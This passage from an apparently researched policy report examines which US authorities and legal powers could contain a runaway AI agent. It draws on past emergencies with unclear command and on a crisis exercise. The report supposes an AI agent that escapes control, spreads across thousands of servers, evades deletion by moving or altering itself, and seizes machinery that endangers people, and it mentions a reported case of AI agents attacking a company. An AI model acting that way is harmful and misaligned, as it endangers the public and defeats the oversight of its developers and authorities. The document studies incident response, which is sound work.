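The main exception is the Insurrection Act, a group of laws that Congress passed between 1792 and 1871, as the Brennan Center's *The Insurrection Act, Explained* describes. It lets the president use federal troops to enforce the law in three situations:

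- A state asks for help against an insurrection. Under the U.S. Code's *Federal aid for State governments*, the request must come from the legislature, or from the governor if the legislature cannot meet.
- Rebellion or unlawful obstruction makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts.
- Violence or conspiracy obstructs federal law, or deprives people of constitutional rights that their state cannot or will not protect.

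An AI agent fits none of these well. Before using troops, the president must order the "insurgents" to disperse and go home, and Congress plainly had crowds of people in mind. A government lawyer could argue that 10,000 servers under an agent's control are an unlawful obstruction of federal law. But the courts would still be open and could issue warrants within hours, so the lawyer would struggle to show that ordinary enforcement had become impracticable.

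Judges might not get to decide whether an emergency justifies invoking the Insurrection Act. In 1827 the Supreme Court held that the president alone decides whether an emergency justifies calling out the militia, though Lawfare points out that Justice Joseph Story, who wrote the opinion, also called this power limited. In January 2026 Trump threatened to invoke the act in Minnesota. State and local leaders there said no emergency warranted it, according to States United's *Sharing the Facts About the Insurrection Act*. In an AI incident, the act would become more relevant if a long power or water outage led to riots.

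### Federal troops and a governor's National Guard

Most military help at home goes to civil authorities, who have to request it. Under the Department of Defense's directive on the subject, officials check each request for legality, cost, risk, the possible use of lethal force, and the effect on the forces' readiness for other work. A local commander can skip this review if a mayor or sheriff asks for help to save lives or prevent great damage and there is no time to consult anyone. Even then, the commander's troops may not exercise compulsory power over civilians.

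Money for a large relief effort usually comes through the Stafford Act, the main disaster law. The act defines a "major disaster" as a natural catastrophe or a fire, flood or explosion, which doesn't cover a software failure that empties a town's water tanks. The president could instead declare an "emergency" under the same act. That term is much broader, but the declaration initially brings no more than $5 million in federal aid.

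The National Guard is under different rules, depending on who commands it.

| Status | Who commands | Who pays | Does the Posse Comitatus Act apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State active duty | Governor | State | No |
| Title 32 | Governor | Federal government | No |
| Federal service (Title 10) | President | Federal government | Yes |

The Congressional Research Service's shorter report of the same name confirms that the Posse Comitatus Act covers the Guard only when it is in federal service. Guard members can therefore lose the power to police a town when the president takes command of them. In the water utility example, a governor who wanted soldiers to guard the treatment works and keep people out would have good reason to keep the Guard under state command. The Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches and seizures, would still apply to the Guard.

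A president has less freedom to take over the National Guard than he had in early 2025. SCOTUSblog reports that in a memorandum of 7 June 2025, Trump cited a statute that he said allowed him to deploy the Guard to US cities. That December, the Supreme Court refused to let him use the statute in Illinois. It applies when the president cannot enforce federal law with "regular forces". The Court thought this probably meant the regular military, so he would need some other legal authority to use regular troops for law enforcement before he could take over the Guard under this statute.

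### Cyber Command

Cyber Command has much clearer authority abroad than at home. Under the U.S. Code's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*, the defense secretary conducts operations in cyberspace, "when appropriately authorized", to defend the United States and its allies, including in response to malicious activity by a foreign power. Congress also classed such operations, when secret, as traditional military activity, so they do not need the formal presidential finding that a covert action by the CIA requires. The secretary must brief the defense committees in Congress every quarter.

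Under a law of December 2022, if the president determines that a foreign power is conducting an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign" of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, he may authorise Cyber Command to respond "in foreign cyberspace". The water utility example may meet neither condition, because the AI agent belongs to a US company and many of its servers are in the United States.

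The general authority is broader because Congress mentioned foreign powers only as an example. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* cites another law, which affirms that the president may direct offensive operations in cyberspace to defend "our Nation, Allies, and interests". The president could probably rely on these laws to attack an AI agent's servers abroad even if no foreign state was behind it. They would be a weak basis for entering a private server in Ohio, because neither expressly overrides the Posse Comitatus Act and no statute can override the Fourth Amendment.

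In 2023, Congress passed a separate provision naming Mexican criminal organisations as targets for cyber operations. It may have thought the general authority for such operations too vague to cover a new kind of target, though the provision refers to that authority and may only confirm it. Congress could pass a similar provision naming runaway AI agents.

### Surveillance by the NSA

Executive Order 12333, which President Ronald Reagan issued in 1981 as the basic charter for the intelligence agencies, restricts what the NSA may do inside the country. Under the order, the NSA collects signals intelligence mainly about foreign powers, organisations and people. The NSA and the other intelligence agencies may collect information about Americans only under procedures that the attorney general has approved.

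Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, the government normally needs an order from a special court to intercept communications inside the United States for intelligence purposes. The court must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or works for one. In an emergency, the attorney general can approve the surveillance first and apply to the court within seven days. The president can't change the act without Congress, as he or she can with Executive Order 12333.

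An AI agent that belongs to a US company is not a foreign power. To get a surveillance order, officials would need evidence that a foreign state was directing the agent, but finding that evidence may be why they want the surveillance.

The NSA can still help without intercepting anything. The executive order allows intelligence agencies to lend equipment and experts to other federal agencies, and to local police when lives are in danger. The lending agency's general counsel must approve each use of experts. NSA specialists could therefore study logs that the water utility gave to the FBI. The CIA could lend experts too, but by law it has no police powers and no internal security role.

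### How the FBI changes private computers

Until 2016, a federal judge could generally authorise a search only within one judicial district, so investigators who wanted to search hacked computers across the country needed warrants from many courts. The Congressional Research Service's *Digital Searches and Seizures* describes two changes that the Supreme Court sent to Congress that April. One allows remote searches of devices whose location is unknown. The other, now Rule 41(b)(6)(B) of the criminal procedure rules, allows a single judge to authorise a remote search of many computers if three conditions hold:

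- Investigators are looking into a violation of section 1030(a)(5) of the federal criminal code, the part of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act that deals with damage to computers.
- Somebody has damaged the computers without authorisation. Installing malware counts as damage.
- The computers are in five or more districts.

The FBI used this kind of authority in April 2021. Hackers had exploited flaws in Microsoft Exchange, an email server program, and left behind web shells, small pieces of code that let them return. Owners removed thousands of these, but hundreds remained. The Justice Department (2021) announced that the FBI had used each remaining web shell of one hacking group to send the server a command to delete the shell. The FBI did not fix the flaws in Exchange or look for other malware. It tried to notify owners afterwards by email or through their internet providers.

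The botnet operation disclosed in January 2024 went further. The Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People's Republic of China used to conceal hacking* describes how Chinese state hackers had taken over hundreds of old home and office routers and used them to hide attacks on US infrastructure. In the affidavit supporting the warrant, which the Justice Department later released, an FBI investigator wrote that the FBI would use the malware's own commands to find infected routers, delete the malware and block its return. The FBI asked to do this at any hour over 14 days, and to wait up to 60 days before telling the owners.

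According to the affidavit, the owners' innocence made no difference, because in 1978 the Supreme Court had allowed warrants to search innocent people's property if it probably held evidence of a crime or tools used to commit one. The FBI limited the intrusion by testing its commands on the routers concerned and collecting none of the owners' content. An owner could undo the blocking by restarting the router, but the router could then be reinfected.

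These operations have become almost routine. In April 2026, the FBI reset hijacked routers in an operation against a Russian military intelligence unit. The Justice Department reported that the unit had used routers belonging to Americans in more than 23 states.

An AI agent on hacked servers would be harder to delete than the router malware. The FBI could send the same command to every router because each ran the same malware, but an agent might alter its files or move when it detected the first deletions. A mistake on a company's server would also do more damage than one on a home router. The committee that drafted the rule expected investigators to install software remotely, so a judge might approve a program that searches for copies of the agent. But a warrant must describe what investigators may search and seize, and an AI tool that chose its own targets, like the hunter/killer AI in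 Vermeer's paper, could easily go beyond what the warrant allows.

### Who committed the crime?

The Rule 41 power over hacked computers depends on a suspected violation of section 1030(a)(5), and an AI agent that acted without instructions may not have committed one. *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that hacking law rests on the assumption that a human intended the break-in, and that Congress may need to act. By August 2026, no court had considered how to establish intent when an AI program caused an intrusion, according to law firms cited in Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026).

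Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) suggests a way around the problem. One part of section 1030(a)(5) covers reckless damage, so a company that switched off a model's safeguards while leaving it connected to outside networks might have broken the law. But the access itself must still be intentional, and the company could say that it never intended its model to enter anyone's server.

A warrant needs only probable cause, which is much less than a conviction requires. A judge would probably sign one on the first day, when a criminal or a foreign state might well be directing the agent. If the developer's logs later showed that nobody had instructed the agent, the FBI might have to stop deleting copies of it, or persuade a judge that the developer's own conduct was a crime while needing the developer's help.

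FBI director Kash Patel added to the doubt at a hearing in September 2026. Asked about AI hacks, he said the bureau should go after people who create models with the intent to commit a crime, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who’s legally responsible?* (2026). Patel was talking about whom to punish, but if the FBI opens investigations only in such cases, it will have no basis for a warrant in a control incident.

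*The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that lawmakers and legal experts are debating whether to hold developers liable under the existing hacking law, the FTC's rules or new federal laws. Responders would need only a narrower change, one that let courts issue warrants to remove a dangerous program from hacked computers whether or not anyone had committed a crime.

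Congress has so far concentrated on reporting and on the Pentagon's own systems, and none of the proposals below would give soldiers new power over private computers at home. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes proposed new reporting requirements for large AI contractors. The House committee's version of the annual defence act for fiscal 2027 would create a programme to track AI incidents inside the department, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. The Senate committee's version would create a new under secretary for cyber matters and allow a separate command for autonomous systems, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. The act was apparently still pending in October, when the Center for American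 Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to add safeguards to it.

### The water utility example in six situations

| Situation | Who acts | Power | Approval needed | Main legal doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The utility consents | CISA and the FBI; the Guard under a governor | Help on request | The utility's | Whose data the utility's consent covers |
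| A cloud company refuses to disconnect a server | FBI | Ordinary search warrant | A judge's | Whether there was a crime |
| Owners do not know their computers are hacked | FBI | Remote search under Rule 41 | One judge's | Whether there was a violation of section 1030(a)(5) |
| Servers are abroad | Foreign police; Cyber Command as a last resort | The other country's law; US military cyber authority | The other government's; the president's or defense secretary's | Whether the United States may act without the other country's consent |
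| A robot is endangering people | Local police; the Guard | Emergency power to protect life | None in advance for police; the governor's for the Guard | What federal troops may do if the police cannot cope |
| A nationwide shutdown | The president, through several departments | Emergency communications, production and economic laws | The president's, usually with a formal declaration | Whether these laws reach data centres |

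The utility's consent removes most of the legal obstacles to working on its own machines. With it, CISA can work on them, the FBI can copy their data, and military specialists can join at a lead agency's request. The legality of monitoring the AI agent live is a little less certain. Federal wiretap law lets the owner of a hacked computer invite investigators to monitor a trespasser's communications, but it defines a trespasser as a "person" who gains access without authorisation, and an AI agent may not count as one. The utility could probably avoid the question by doing the monitoring itself, since the same law allows network operators to protect their own systems.

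A cloud company might refuse because the agent looks like an ordinary paying customer. With a warrant, the FBI could seize or copy the rented server, even if nobody suspected the company of anything, but it could not use the warrant to direct the company's engineers or close a whole cloud region. CISA could only advise the company, as it advised most SolarWinds customers. The EPA can issue emergency orders to protect drinking water if state and local authorities have not acted. But the threat must be contamination or an intentional act, so an unintended failure may fall outside this power too. The governor may have wider emergency powers under state law.

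The hacked computers should easily meet the five-district condition, because the agent is in twelve states and every state has at least one federal district. The remote warrant covers only damaged computers, so the FBI could not use it for the rented servers. CISA can help find the owners by subpoenaing internet providers to identify who runs a vulnerable device connected with critical infrastructure. This power lets CISA warn the owner but not access the machine.

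In the three other countries, the United States would normally rely on police cooperation. In 2026, US authorities disrupted the control servers of four botnets while Canada and Germany acted against the people who ran them, according to the Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks*. The FBI would be unwise to rely on a US warrant abroad, and in the Chinese botnet case it searched only routers in the United States. If a government refused to help, the president could turn to Cyber Command. The American legal argument would be fairly strong, but governments disagree about whether entering a server in another country without permission violates its sovereignty.

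Suppose next that the agent takes over an automated excavator at the treatment works and drives it towards the staff. Local police can enter without a warrant when life is in immediate danger, and they can disable the machine. The governor's Guard could bring heavier equipment. If a mayor asked a nearby federal base for help, its commander could probably send engineers to stop the excavator, because this protects life without forcing anyone to obey. Keeping the owner off the site afterwards would look much more like police work, so the soldiers should hand the site over to the police as soon as the danger has passed.

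### A nationwide shutdown

No law clearly gives the president a switch for the country's data centres, and all the likely candidates come from an earlier period.

Section 706 of the Communications Act has the most direct wording. It lets the president close radio stations and other transmitters after proclaiming a national emergency, but he may close "any facility or station for wire communication" only after proclaiming a state or threat of war. An AI agent in a data centre depends mostly on cables, so the president would need the power over wires. Congress added that power in 1942, with telephones and telegraphs in mind, and no court appears to have settled whether it covers data centres. The government could argue that a data centre is part of the communications network, and its owner could answer that it processes information and only incidentally sends it.

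The Defense Production Act of 1950 may be more useful. It lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other work and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence, which includes protecting critical infrastructure. He could use it to get replacement pump controllers for the utility or computing power to search for the agent. The Commerce Department's rules under the act allow orders that prohibit the use of particular facilities. Such an order could in theory close a data centre, but nobody has tested one against an AI company. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the act only to make developers report on their most powerful models, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The act's main powers are temporary. The 2018 renewal ran to 30 September 2025, so any order now depends on a later extension.

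Economic emergency powers require a foreign connection. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the president can block transactions and property in which foreigners have an interest, if the threat comes wholly or largely from abroad. If a foreign state was renting the servers through a front company, the president could make US cloud companies cut it off. The act would not cover an American company's own AI agent on American servers. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the act does not allow the president to impose tariffs, so government lawyers cannot count on judges to find new powers in its general wording.

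A separate law covers electricity. Once the president has declared a grid security emergency, the energy secretary can order power companies to take steps to protect or restore the grid. An order to cut off a data centre might qualify if an agent running there was attacking the grid. Cutting off every data centre to stop an agent that threatened something else would go against the law's purpose, which is to keep electricity flowing.

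Deploying soldiers would not give the president legal authority he or she otherwise lacked. The older Congressional Research Service summary notes constitutional obstacles to using the military to nationalise an industry. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. A president today would probably cite several statutes in one order and hope that companies obeyed before anyone sued. A company that believed in the danger might cooperate without an order, but a sceptical one could ask a judge to suspend it. If the judge agreed, that company's data centres would keep running.

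## What happened in earlier emergencies when command was unclear?

In earlier US emergencies, officials often lost time even though somebody had the authority and equipment to act. Sometimes the people who first saw the danger did not know whom to tell, or had to go through too many others. In one case, two agencies each thought the decision was theirs. In most cases the government settled who was in charge after the emergency, but it did so in advance for accidents with nuclear weapons.

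### Eligible Receiver 97

In June 1997 the US military held an unannounced exercise, Eligible Receiver 97, to test its response to an attack on computer networks. Martelle (2018), in *Eligible Receiver 97*, says an NSA team played hackers from North Korea, Iran and Cuba who wanted to make Washington change its policies. The team simulated attacks on power systems and emergency telephone lines in American cities. It also broke into real military computers with tools easily found on the internet. The team's chief targeting officer said the defenders were on the run by the third day, although his team had used only about 30% of what it could have.

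According to *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97*, slides prepared in 1999 for the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services), the military had little ability to detect network attacks. It also had no structure for coordinating the defence of its own networks and no way of working with the rest of the government, allies or companies.

Participants also found it hard to say whether the police or the military should respond. In *Observation Report*, a Marine Corps general's notes on the exercise, Byron wrote that it was not easy to tell a series of crimes from a concerted attack on the country. That distinction would help decide whether law enforcement or the Department of Defense had jurisdiction. He added that the administration would have to avoid appearing to violate the Posse Comitatus rules.

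### Solar Sunrise

Eight months later, real hackers broke into at least 11 military systems. The intrusions, code-named Solar Sunrise, lasted from 1 to 26 February 1998. The hackers used a well-known software flaw and reached only unclassified systems, but the armed forces relied on these systems for transport, pay and medical supplies.

The timing made the intrusions look like an act of war. The United States was sending about 2,000 Marines to the Persian Gulf during a dispute with Iraq over weapons inspections. Investigators traced some of the traffic to an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates that was one of the few gateways into Iraq (National Security Archive, 2023). *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers* (Kozaryn, 1998) reports that defence and justice officials had to find out quickly whether they were dealing with ordinary hackers or an Iraqi cyberattack. On 26 February the FBI served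 warrants on two 16-year-old boys in California. A teenager in Israel had been guiding them.

The investigation took weeks partly because the hackers had routed their attacks through other people's computers, including some at Harvard. Investigators needed a court order or the owner's consent to look at each one. Harvard handed over its system records on 13 February, but according to an FBI memo of 24 February, agents were still asking the university's users for permission to copy everything.

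Accounts differ on whether anyone was in charge. *JTF-GNO History*, an official history of the military unit that grew out of these events, concludes that "no one took charge". Michael Vatis, who ran a new multi-agency centre at the FBI, told the National Security Archive that having one body coordinate the investigation had led to a fast result. Vatis was praising his own centre, but both accounts can be right, because the FBI centre coordinated the search for the hackers while nobody directed the defence of the military's networks. Today's cyber plan separates these jobs into threat response and asset response.

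### The first joint command for network defence

At a Pentagon meeting after the exercise, Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre asked about 30 people who was in charge. In the Atlantic Council's *Lessons From Our Cyber Past* (2012), a transcript of a discussion among early cyber commanders, Air Force general John Campbell says he can't remember whether he raised his hand or jumped because somebody poked him. Another general at the meeting thought somebody had kicked Campbell's chair. Campbell got the job of following up the exercise and later became the first commander of the Joint Task Force for Computer Network Defense.

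The military considered several alternatives. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs many of the military's networks, had the staff and a round-the-clock operations centre, but it was outside the chain of command and had limited influence over the commands that used the networks. An existing combatant command could give orders, but the services would first have had to agree on which one. The Joint Chiefs chose a temporary task force in July 1998, and it started work on 30 December with a planned staff of 24. They based it at the Defense Information Systems Agency and made the task force's commander the agency's deputy head, so that the same person could give orders and call on the agency's technicians.

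The services also argued about how much power the task force should have. The Navy resisted a rule that would have given the task force automatic authority over a unit's systems once an alert reached a certain level, according to the National Security Archive's *Joint Task Force Computer Network Defense 20 Years Later* (2019). The objection was reasonable because central control could have made the unit's other work harder, and a ship may need its network most when it is under attack. A water utility could object for the same reason if an outside commander told it to disconnect its pumps.

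Within the military, the reform seems to have worked. *DOD set to fight hackers both foreign and domestic* (Route Fifty, 1999) reported Campbell as saying that the time when no one was in charge was over. One of the task force's first achievements was a shared set of terms for different kinds of intrusion, which each command had previously described in its own way. When malware spread through the military's networks in 2008, the task force's successor directed the defence teams of 64 commands, services and agencies. The evidence for that success comes from the unit's own history, which praises it heavily. In 2010 the Pentagon merged the unit into the new Cyber Command.

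The government needed an exercise, a real attack and more than 18 months to put one person in charge of defending a single department's networks. The secretary of defense could overrule the Navy, but nobody below the president can overrule both the FBI and CISA. The task force's authority also covered only the military's own networks, much as CISA's order in the SolarWinds response bound only federal civilian agencies.

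### Air traffic control and air defence on 11 September 2001

On the morning of 11 September 2001, civilian air traffic controllers could see that something was wrong with the hijacked airliners, but only the military had fighter jets. The 9/11 Commission, the independent body that investigated the attacks, reconstructed the exchange between the controllers and the military in its 2004 report.

Under the hijacking procedure, a controller would tell a supervisor, who would pass the news up to the headquarters of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A hijack coordinator there would ask the Pentagon's command centre for a military escort. The command centre would seek approval from the defense secretary's office, and the order would then go down through the air defence command, NORAD, to a fighter base. The procedure was designed for cases in which the hijacker wanted to negotiate, the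 aircraft was easy to find and there was plenty of time.

Controllers in Boston skipped most of these steps and called the regional air defence centre directly at 8:38. Their call gave the military nine minutes' warning before American Airlines Flight 11 hit the World Trade Center, the longest warning it had for any of the four aircraft. The military learned of the second hijacking at about the time the second plane hit the other tower.

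The handover failed most clearly with United Airlines Flight 93. At 9:36 the FAA's centre in Cleveland asked whether anyone had requested fighters, and offered to call a nearby military base. The FAA's national command centre replied that people much higher up had to make that decision and were working on it. Nobody at FAA headquarters had asked the military for help by the time the flight crashed at 10:03, after passengers fought the hijackers. The air defence centre first heard about the aircraft at 10:07.

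Orders also failed to reach the people who were meant to carry them out. Vice President Dick Cheney passed on authority to shoot down hijacked aircraft, and the regional air defence centre received it at 10:31. Its commanders did not pass the order to their pilots because they were unsure how the pilots would or should act on it. Leaders in Washington thought the fighters above them had permission to shoot, while the pilots understood that they should only identify aircraft.

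A faster handover might not have saved anyone, since the regional centre had only four armed fighter jets ready, at two bases. But the case shows the danger of requiring several people to approve a request before the responder hears of it. The cyber plan's rule that federal agencies must rapidly alert one another is better, but it does not apply to an engineer at a cloud company who notices a customer behaving strangely.

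After the September 11 attacks, the government created Northern Command, a military command for defending the US homeland. The FAA also kept a telephone conference permanently open to link its controllers with the military and other agencies. An open line saves the time it takes to find the right person, but somebody still has to realise that there is something to report.

### The Fire Scout near Washington

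On 2 August 2010, Navy operators in Maryland lost their link to a Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter on a test flight. Instead of following its preset procedure for a lost link, the helicopter flew about 23 miles north-west into the restricted airspace around Washington, coming within about 40 miles of the city. After roughly half an hour, the operators regained control from a second ground station and brought the helicopter back. The Navy blamed a software fault and grounded its other Fire Scouts.

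This case is the closest of these to a control incident. Nobody had attacked the helicopter or told it to go to Washington, and the automatic safeguard failed along with the link. The operators noticed the problem first and had the best means of solving it. Admiral James Winnefeld, who led both NORAD and Northern Command, later described the military's choice as whether to shoot the helicopter down or let it run out of fuel and, with luck, crash in a farmer's field.

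Air defence never had to fire, so the case is weak evidence about how well the handover would have worked. It is stronger evidence for giving the operator a second, independent way to regain control. A developer could similarly keep a means of stopping its agents outside the systems that the agents can reach.

### The El Paso airspace closure

Late on 10 February 2026, the FAA ordered the airspace over El Paso, Texas, closed up to 18,000 feet for ten days, but lifted the order about eight hours later, according to *Surprise US military plans to use counter-drone laser triggered El Paso airspace* (Muntean, Bertrand and colleagues, 2026). Airlines cancelled 14 flights, and medical evacuation flights had to divert to an airport about 45 miles away. In NPR's *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology* (2026), the city's mayor complained that nobody had coordinated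 with the airport or the hospitals.

The administration first said that the military and the FAA had been stopping a Mexican drug cartel's drone. Unnamed officials instead told reporters that the Pentagon had lent an anti-drone laser to Customs and Border Protection, whose officers fired it near the airport before the FAA had finished its safety review. CBS News' *Airspace closure followed spat over drone-related tests and party balloon shoot-down* and other outlets reported that the target turned out to be a metallic party balloon. One official told CBS that the operations that week had also disabled at least one cartel drone.

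Both sides had legal authority. The FAA controls civilian airspace, and the law lets the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security act against dangerous drones if they coordinate with the FAA. Demirjian reports in *FAA says military can use anti-drone lasers in U.S. airspace* that the agencies had argued for months about whether coordinating meant getting the FAA's permission. They had arranged to meet on 20 February to discuss the laser.

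At a Senate hearing two weeks after the closure, Pentagon official Mark Ditlevson argued that the law required coordination but not approval. He said the Pentagon had shared data with the FAA for over 14 months and notified it before the laser was fired. Senator Tim Kaine cited reports that the notice came only minutes before, according to Roll Call's *Senators question Pentagon official over El Paso airspace closure* (2026). The FAA's administrator closed the airspace without alerting the White House, the Pentagon or Homeland Security, CBS's sources said. The FAA lifted the closure within minutes of a discussion in the office of Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff.

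Neither side admitted a mistake. Ditlevson told the senators that "this was not a failure", and the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, stood by the decision to close the airspace (Insurance Journal, *Duffy Will Brief Congress Next Week on El Paso Shutdown*, 2026). Later that month, soldiers near Fort Hancock, about 50 miles away, used the same type of laser to shoot down another drone, which belonged to Customs and Border Protection, according to lawmakers cited in Funk and Toropin's *US military uses laser to take down CBP drone, lawmakers say* (2026). The FAA closed more airspace.

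In March the FAA and the Pentagon finally tested the laser together by firing it at the body of a Boeing 767 on the ground. They concluded that its automatic shutoff worked and that the beam could not do catastrophic damage to an airliner even at maximum effective range, according to Military Times' *US military eyes high-energy ‘laser dome’ for domestic air defense* (2026). They announced a safety agreement on 10 April. The military was using the laser at the border again in August, when it shot down three drones in two days.

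The test settled the argument about the laser's safety, but perhaps not the one about permission. The FAA (2026) announced that the military would "continue to coordinate with the FAA", but the agencies had disagreed about the word "coordinate". Senator Tammy Duckworth asked three inspectors general to investigate how the agencies had worked together. Lopez (2026) reported in *US Rep. Gabe Vasquez seeks report on what caused El Paso airport* that a New Mexico congressman was still seeking a Pentagon report on the subject in June.

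The word "coordination" could also cause trouble in an AI incident. Under the 2024 draft of the cyber plan, Cyber Command may act against some foreign threats in coordination with civil authorities. Suppose it wanted to disable a foreign server that was running an AI agent, but a US hospital also used the server and CISA objected. Cyber Command could reply that telling CISA counted as coordination, and the dispute might have to go to the White House while the agent kept running.

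When more responders have the power to act, more of them need to coordinate. Two months before the El Paso closure, Congress had allowed more law enforcement agencies to bring down drones. The Independent's *What to know about the counter drone technology that triggered the closure* pointed out that this could make such clashes more likely.

### Roles agreed before a nuclear weapon accident

US agencies decide in advance who leads the federal response to a nuclear weapon accident. The department that has custody of the weapon is in charge. This is usually the Department of Defense, but the Department of Energy leads if the weapon is at one of its plants or in one of its convoys.

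Under the plans, the nearest suitable military base sends an initial force to save lives, secure the site and report what has happened. A larger task force under a general or admiral then takes over. Military bomb disposal teams make the weapon safe with help from Energy Department scientists, who know how it was built. The military can declare a temporary defence area on private land so that soldiers have clear authority to keep people out. State and local officials remain responsible for the public outside that area. If somebody has stolen the weapon or caused the accident deliberately, the FBI leads the criminal investigation.

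This arrangement avoids several of the failures above. The first force can start before it knows the cause, and its commander knows who will replace him. The specialists' place in the response is set in advance, whereas NIST's AI testing centre has no defined seat in the cyber coordination group. Agencies have also practised together, including in large exercises in the Nevada desert from 1979.

The Pentagon has listed 32 accidents with nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. In January 1966, a US bomber collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares in Spain, and its four hydrogen bombs fell. None caused a nuclear explosion, but two scattered plutonium over farmland, and the Navy took about 80 days to recover the last one from the sea.

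Even when agencies had agreed on their roles, they did not always share information. In September 1980 a missile exploded in its silo near Damascus, Arkansas, and threw its warhead clear. The Air Force at first refused to confirm to state officials that there was a warhead, although those officials had to protect the people nearby. If an AI developer kept an agent's records secret, a governor could similarly have to protect people without knowing what the danger was.

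| Case | Who detected the problem | Who had authority | Who had the means | Where the handover failed | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible Receiver and Solar Sunrise, 1997–98 | Military network staff, with difficulty | Each command over its own systems; FBI over the investigation | Network staff, FBI, owners of computers along the route | Nobody directed the defence of all military networks | A joint task force, later part of Cyber Command |
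| 11 September 2001 | Civilian controllers | FAA to ask for help; president and defense secretary to permit a shootdown | Air defence fighters | Requests stalled on the way up and orders on the way down | Northern Command; a permanent telephone conference |
| Fire Scout, 2010 | Navy operators | Navy over the helicopter; NORAD over air defence | Navy operators; fighters as a last resort | The automatic safeguard failed; the operators recovered before anyone had to shoot | Navy grounded the type over the software fault |
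| El Paso, 2026 | Border agency, which mistook a balloon for a drone; FAA saw a risk to aircraft | Pentagon and Homeland Security over drones; FAA over airspace | Border agency with a military laser; FAA could stop flights | Agencies disagreed about what "coordinate" meant | Joint tests and a safety agreement |
| Nuclear weapon accidents | Usually the crew or unit with the weapon | The department with custody | Military teams and Energy Department scientists | Secrecy kept state officials in the dark in 1980 | Joint plans and exercises over several decades |

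### Where the comparisons fail

Winnefeld could consider waiting because the Fire Scout was a single aircraft that would run out of fuel and come down within hours. An AI agent on 10,000 servers can keep running for as long as the machines have power. Shutting down one copy leaves 9,999, and waiting may give the agent time to make more.

Responders also knew who owned most of these machines. The Navy knew the Fire Scout was its own, and every American nuclear weapon is in the custody of a particular department, so the government can decide in advance who will lead. When an AI agent enters a water utility's computers, its owner may be unknown. OpenAI did not learn that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended. If the lead went to whoever had custody of the agent, nobody would be in charge on the first day unless someone else led until the owner was known.

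Solar Sunrise is a better comparison in this respect, because investigators had to trace software activity through strangers' computers. However, the FBI could find and stop the teenagers behind it, while in a control incident there may be nobody to arrest.

Officials can misunderstand each other even when they use the same term. Stix and colleagues note that "loss of control" in aviation can mean that a remote pilot cannot command an uncrewed aircraft, while in the nuclear field it can mean a runaway chain reaction or a missing radioactive source. An aviation official might use the term for half an hour without a radio link, which is far less serious than what most AI researchers mean by it.

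The cases are also a biased sample. Investigators write long reports about handovers that fail and rarely about those that work, so the record probably makes unclear command look more common than it is. All the cases are American, and most of the responders were public bodies that answered to the same president, not private companies.

The hardest difference to plan for is that responders to an AI incident may not be able to tell when the emergency is over. At Palomares the Americans knew that the bomber had carried four bombs, so they kept looking after they had found three. People searching for copies of an AI agent may not know how many there are.

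## What do crisis exercises show?

Crisis exercises suggest that officials who misjudge the cause of an AI incident could respond in a way that makes it worse. In one US exercise, players wanted to mobilise against China if China had attacked, but to cooperate with it quickly if an AI was out of control. The exercises are much weaker evidence about who should lead, because in most of them the players begin as a cabinet or a White House committee that is already meeting.

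### The Robot Insurgency exercise

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) give the fullest public account in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*. They ran the same two-hour exercise four times for RAND over two months from spring 2025. Players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. A facilitator played the national security adviser and chaired the meeting. Each player represented a department but could use their own judgement, and players did not have to prepare.

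The first turn began after a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power utilities. The attack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted services across the country, and other countries reported similar attacks. Nobody knew who was responsible, but the players had to recommend a response to the president.

In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents acting on their own had carried out the attack. The agents had since spread through computer-controlled machinery around the world and begun to take over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

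A week without an answer was a realistic assumption, as the Hugging Face case later showed.

### Why the responses were incompatible

The players' advice depended on whom they suspected:

- **China.** Players said that a Chinese attack would be an act of war. They wanted a forceful response that would keep Beijing from acting elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait.
- **Terrorists.** The United States might need a broad international coalition, and players wanted China to be part of it.
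- **An AI agent acting on its own.** The United States would have to cooperate with China quickly to lock down networks before the agent spread further.

Players thought it would be very difficult to rush forces towards Taiwan while asking Beijing for close cooperation. The same conflict could arise in a much smaller incident. If one of the three foreign countries in the water utility example were China, US officials would have to tell Beijing which machines the agent was using and how to recognise it before the servers there could be shut down. If the Chinese government was directing the agent, this would show the attacker how much US officials knew. But if it wasn't, withholding the information would leave the agent running.

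Officials could start with the measures that are easiest to reverse. They can withdraw a request for help, but China might respond to a mobilisation with its own before anyone had found the cause of the incident. However, a hostile state could take advantage of a delay. The players worried about this and wanted ways to deter other countries from exploiting the crisis. Uncertainty about further attacks also pushed them towards more aggressive and preventive measures, even disruptive ones.

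The possible causes may also overlap, since China could have built the agent and then lost control of it. Chinese engineers would then have the model's weights and logs, and the United States would most need their help when it had strong reason to suspect their government.

### Measures for any cause

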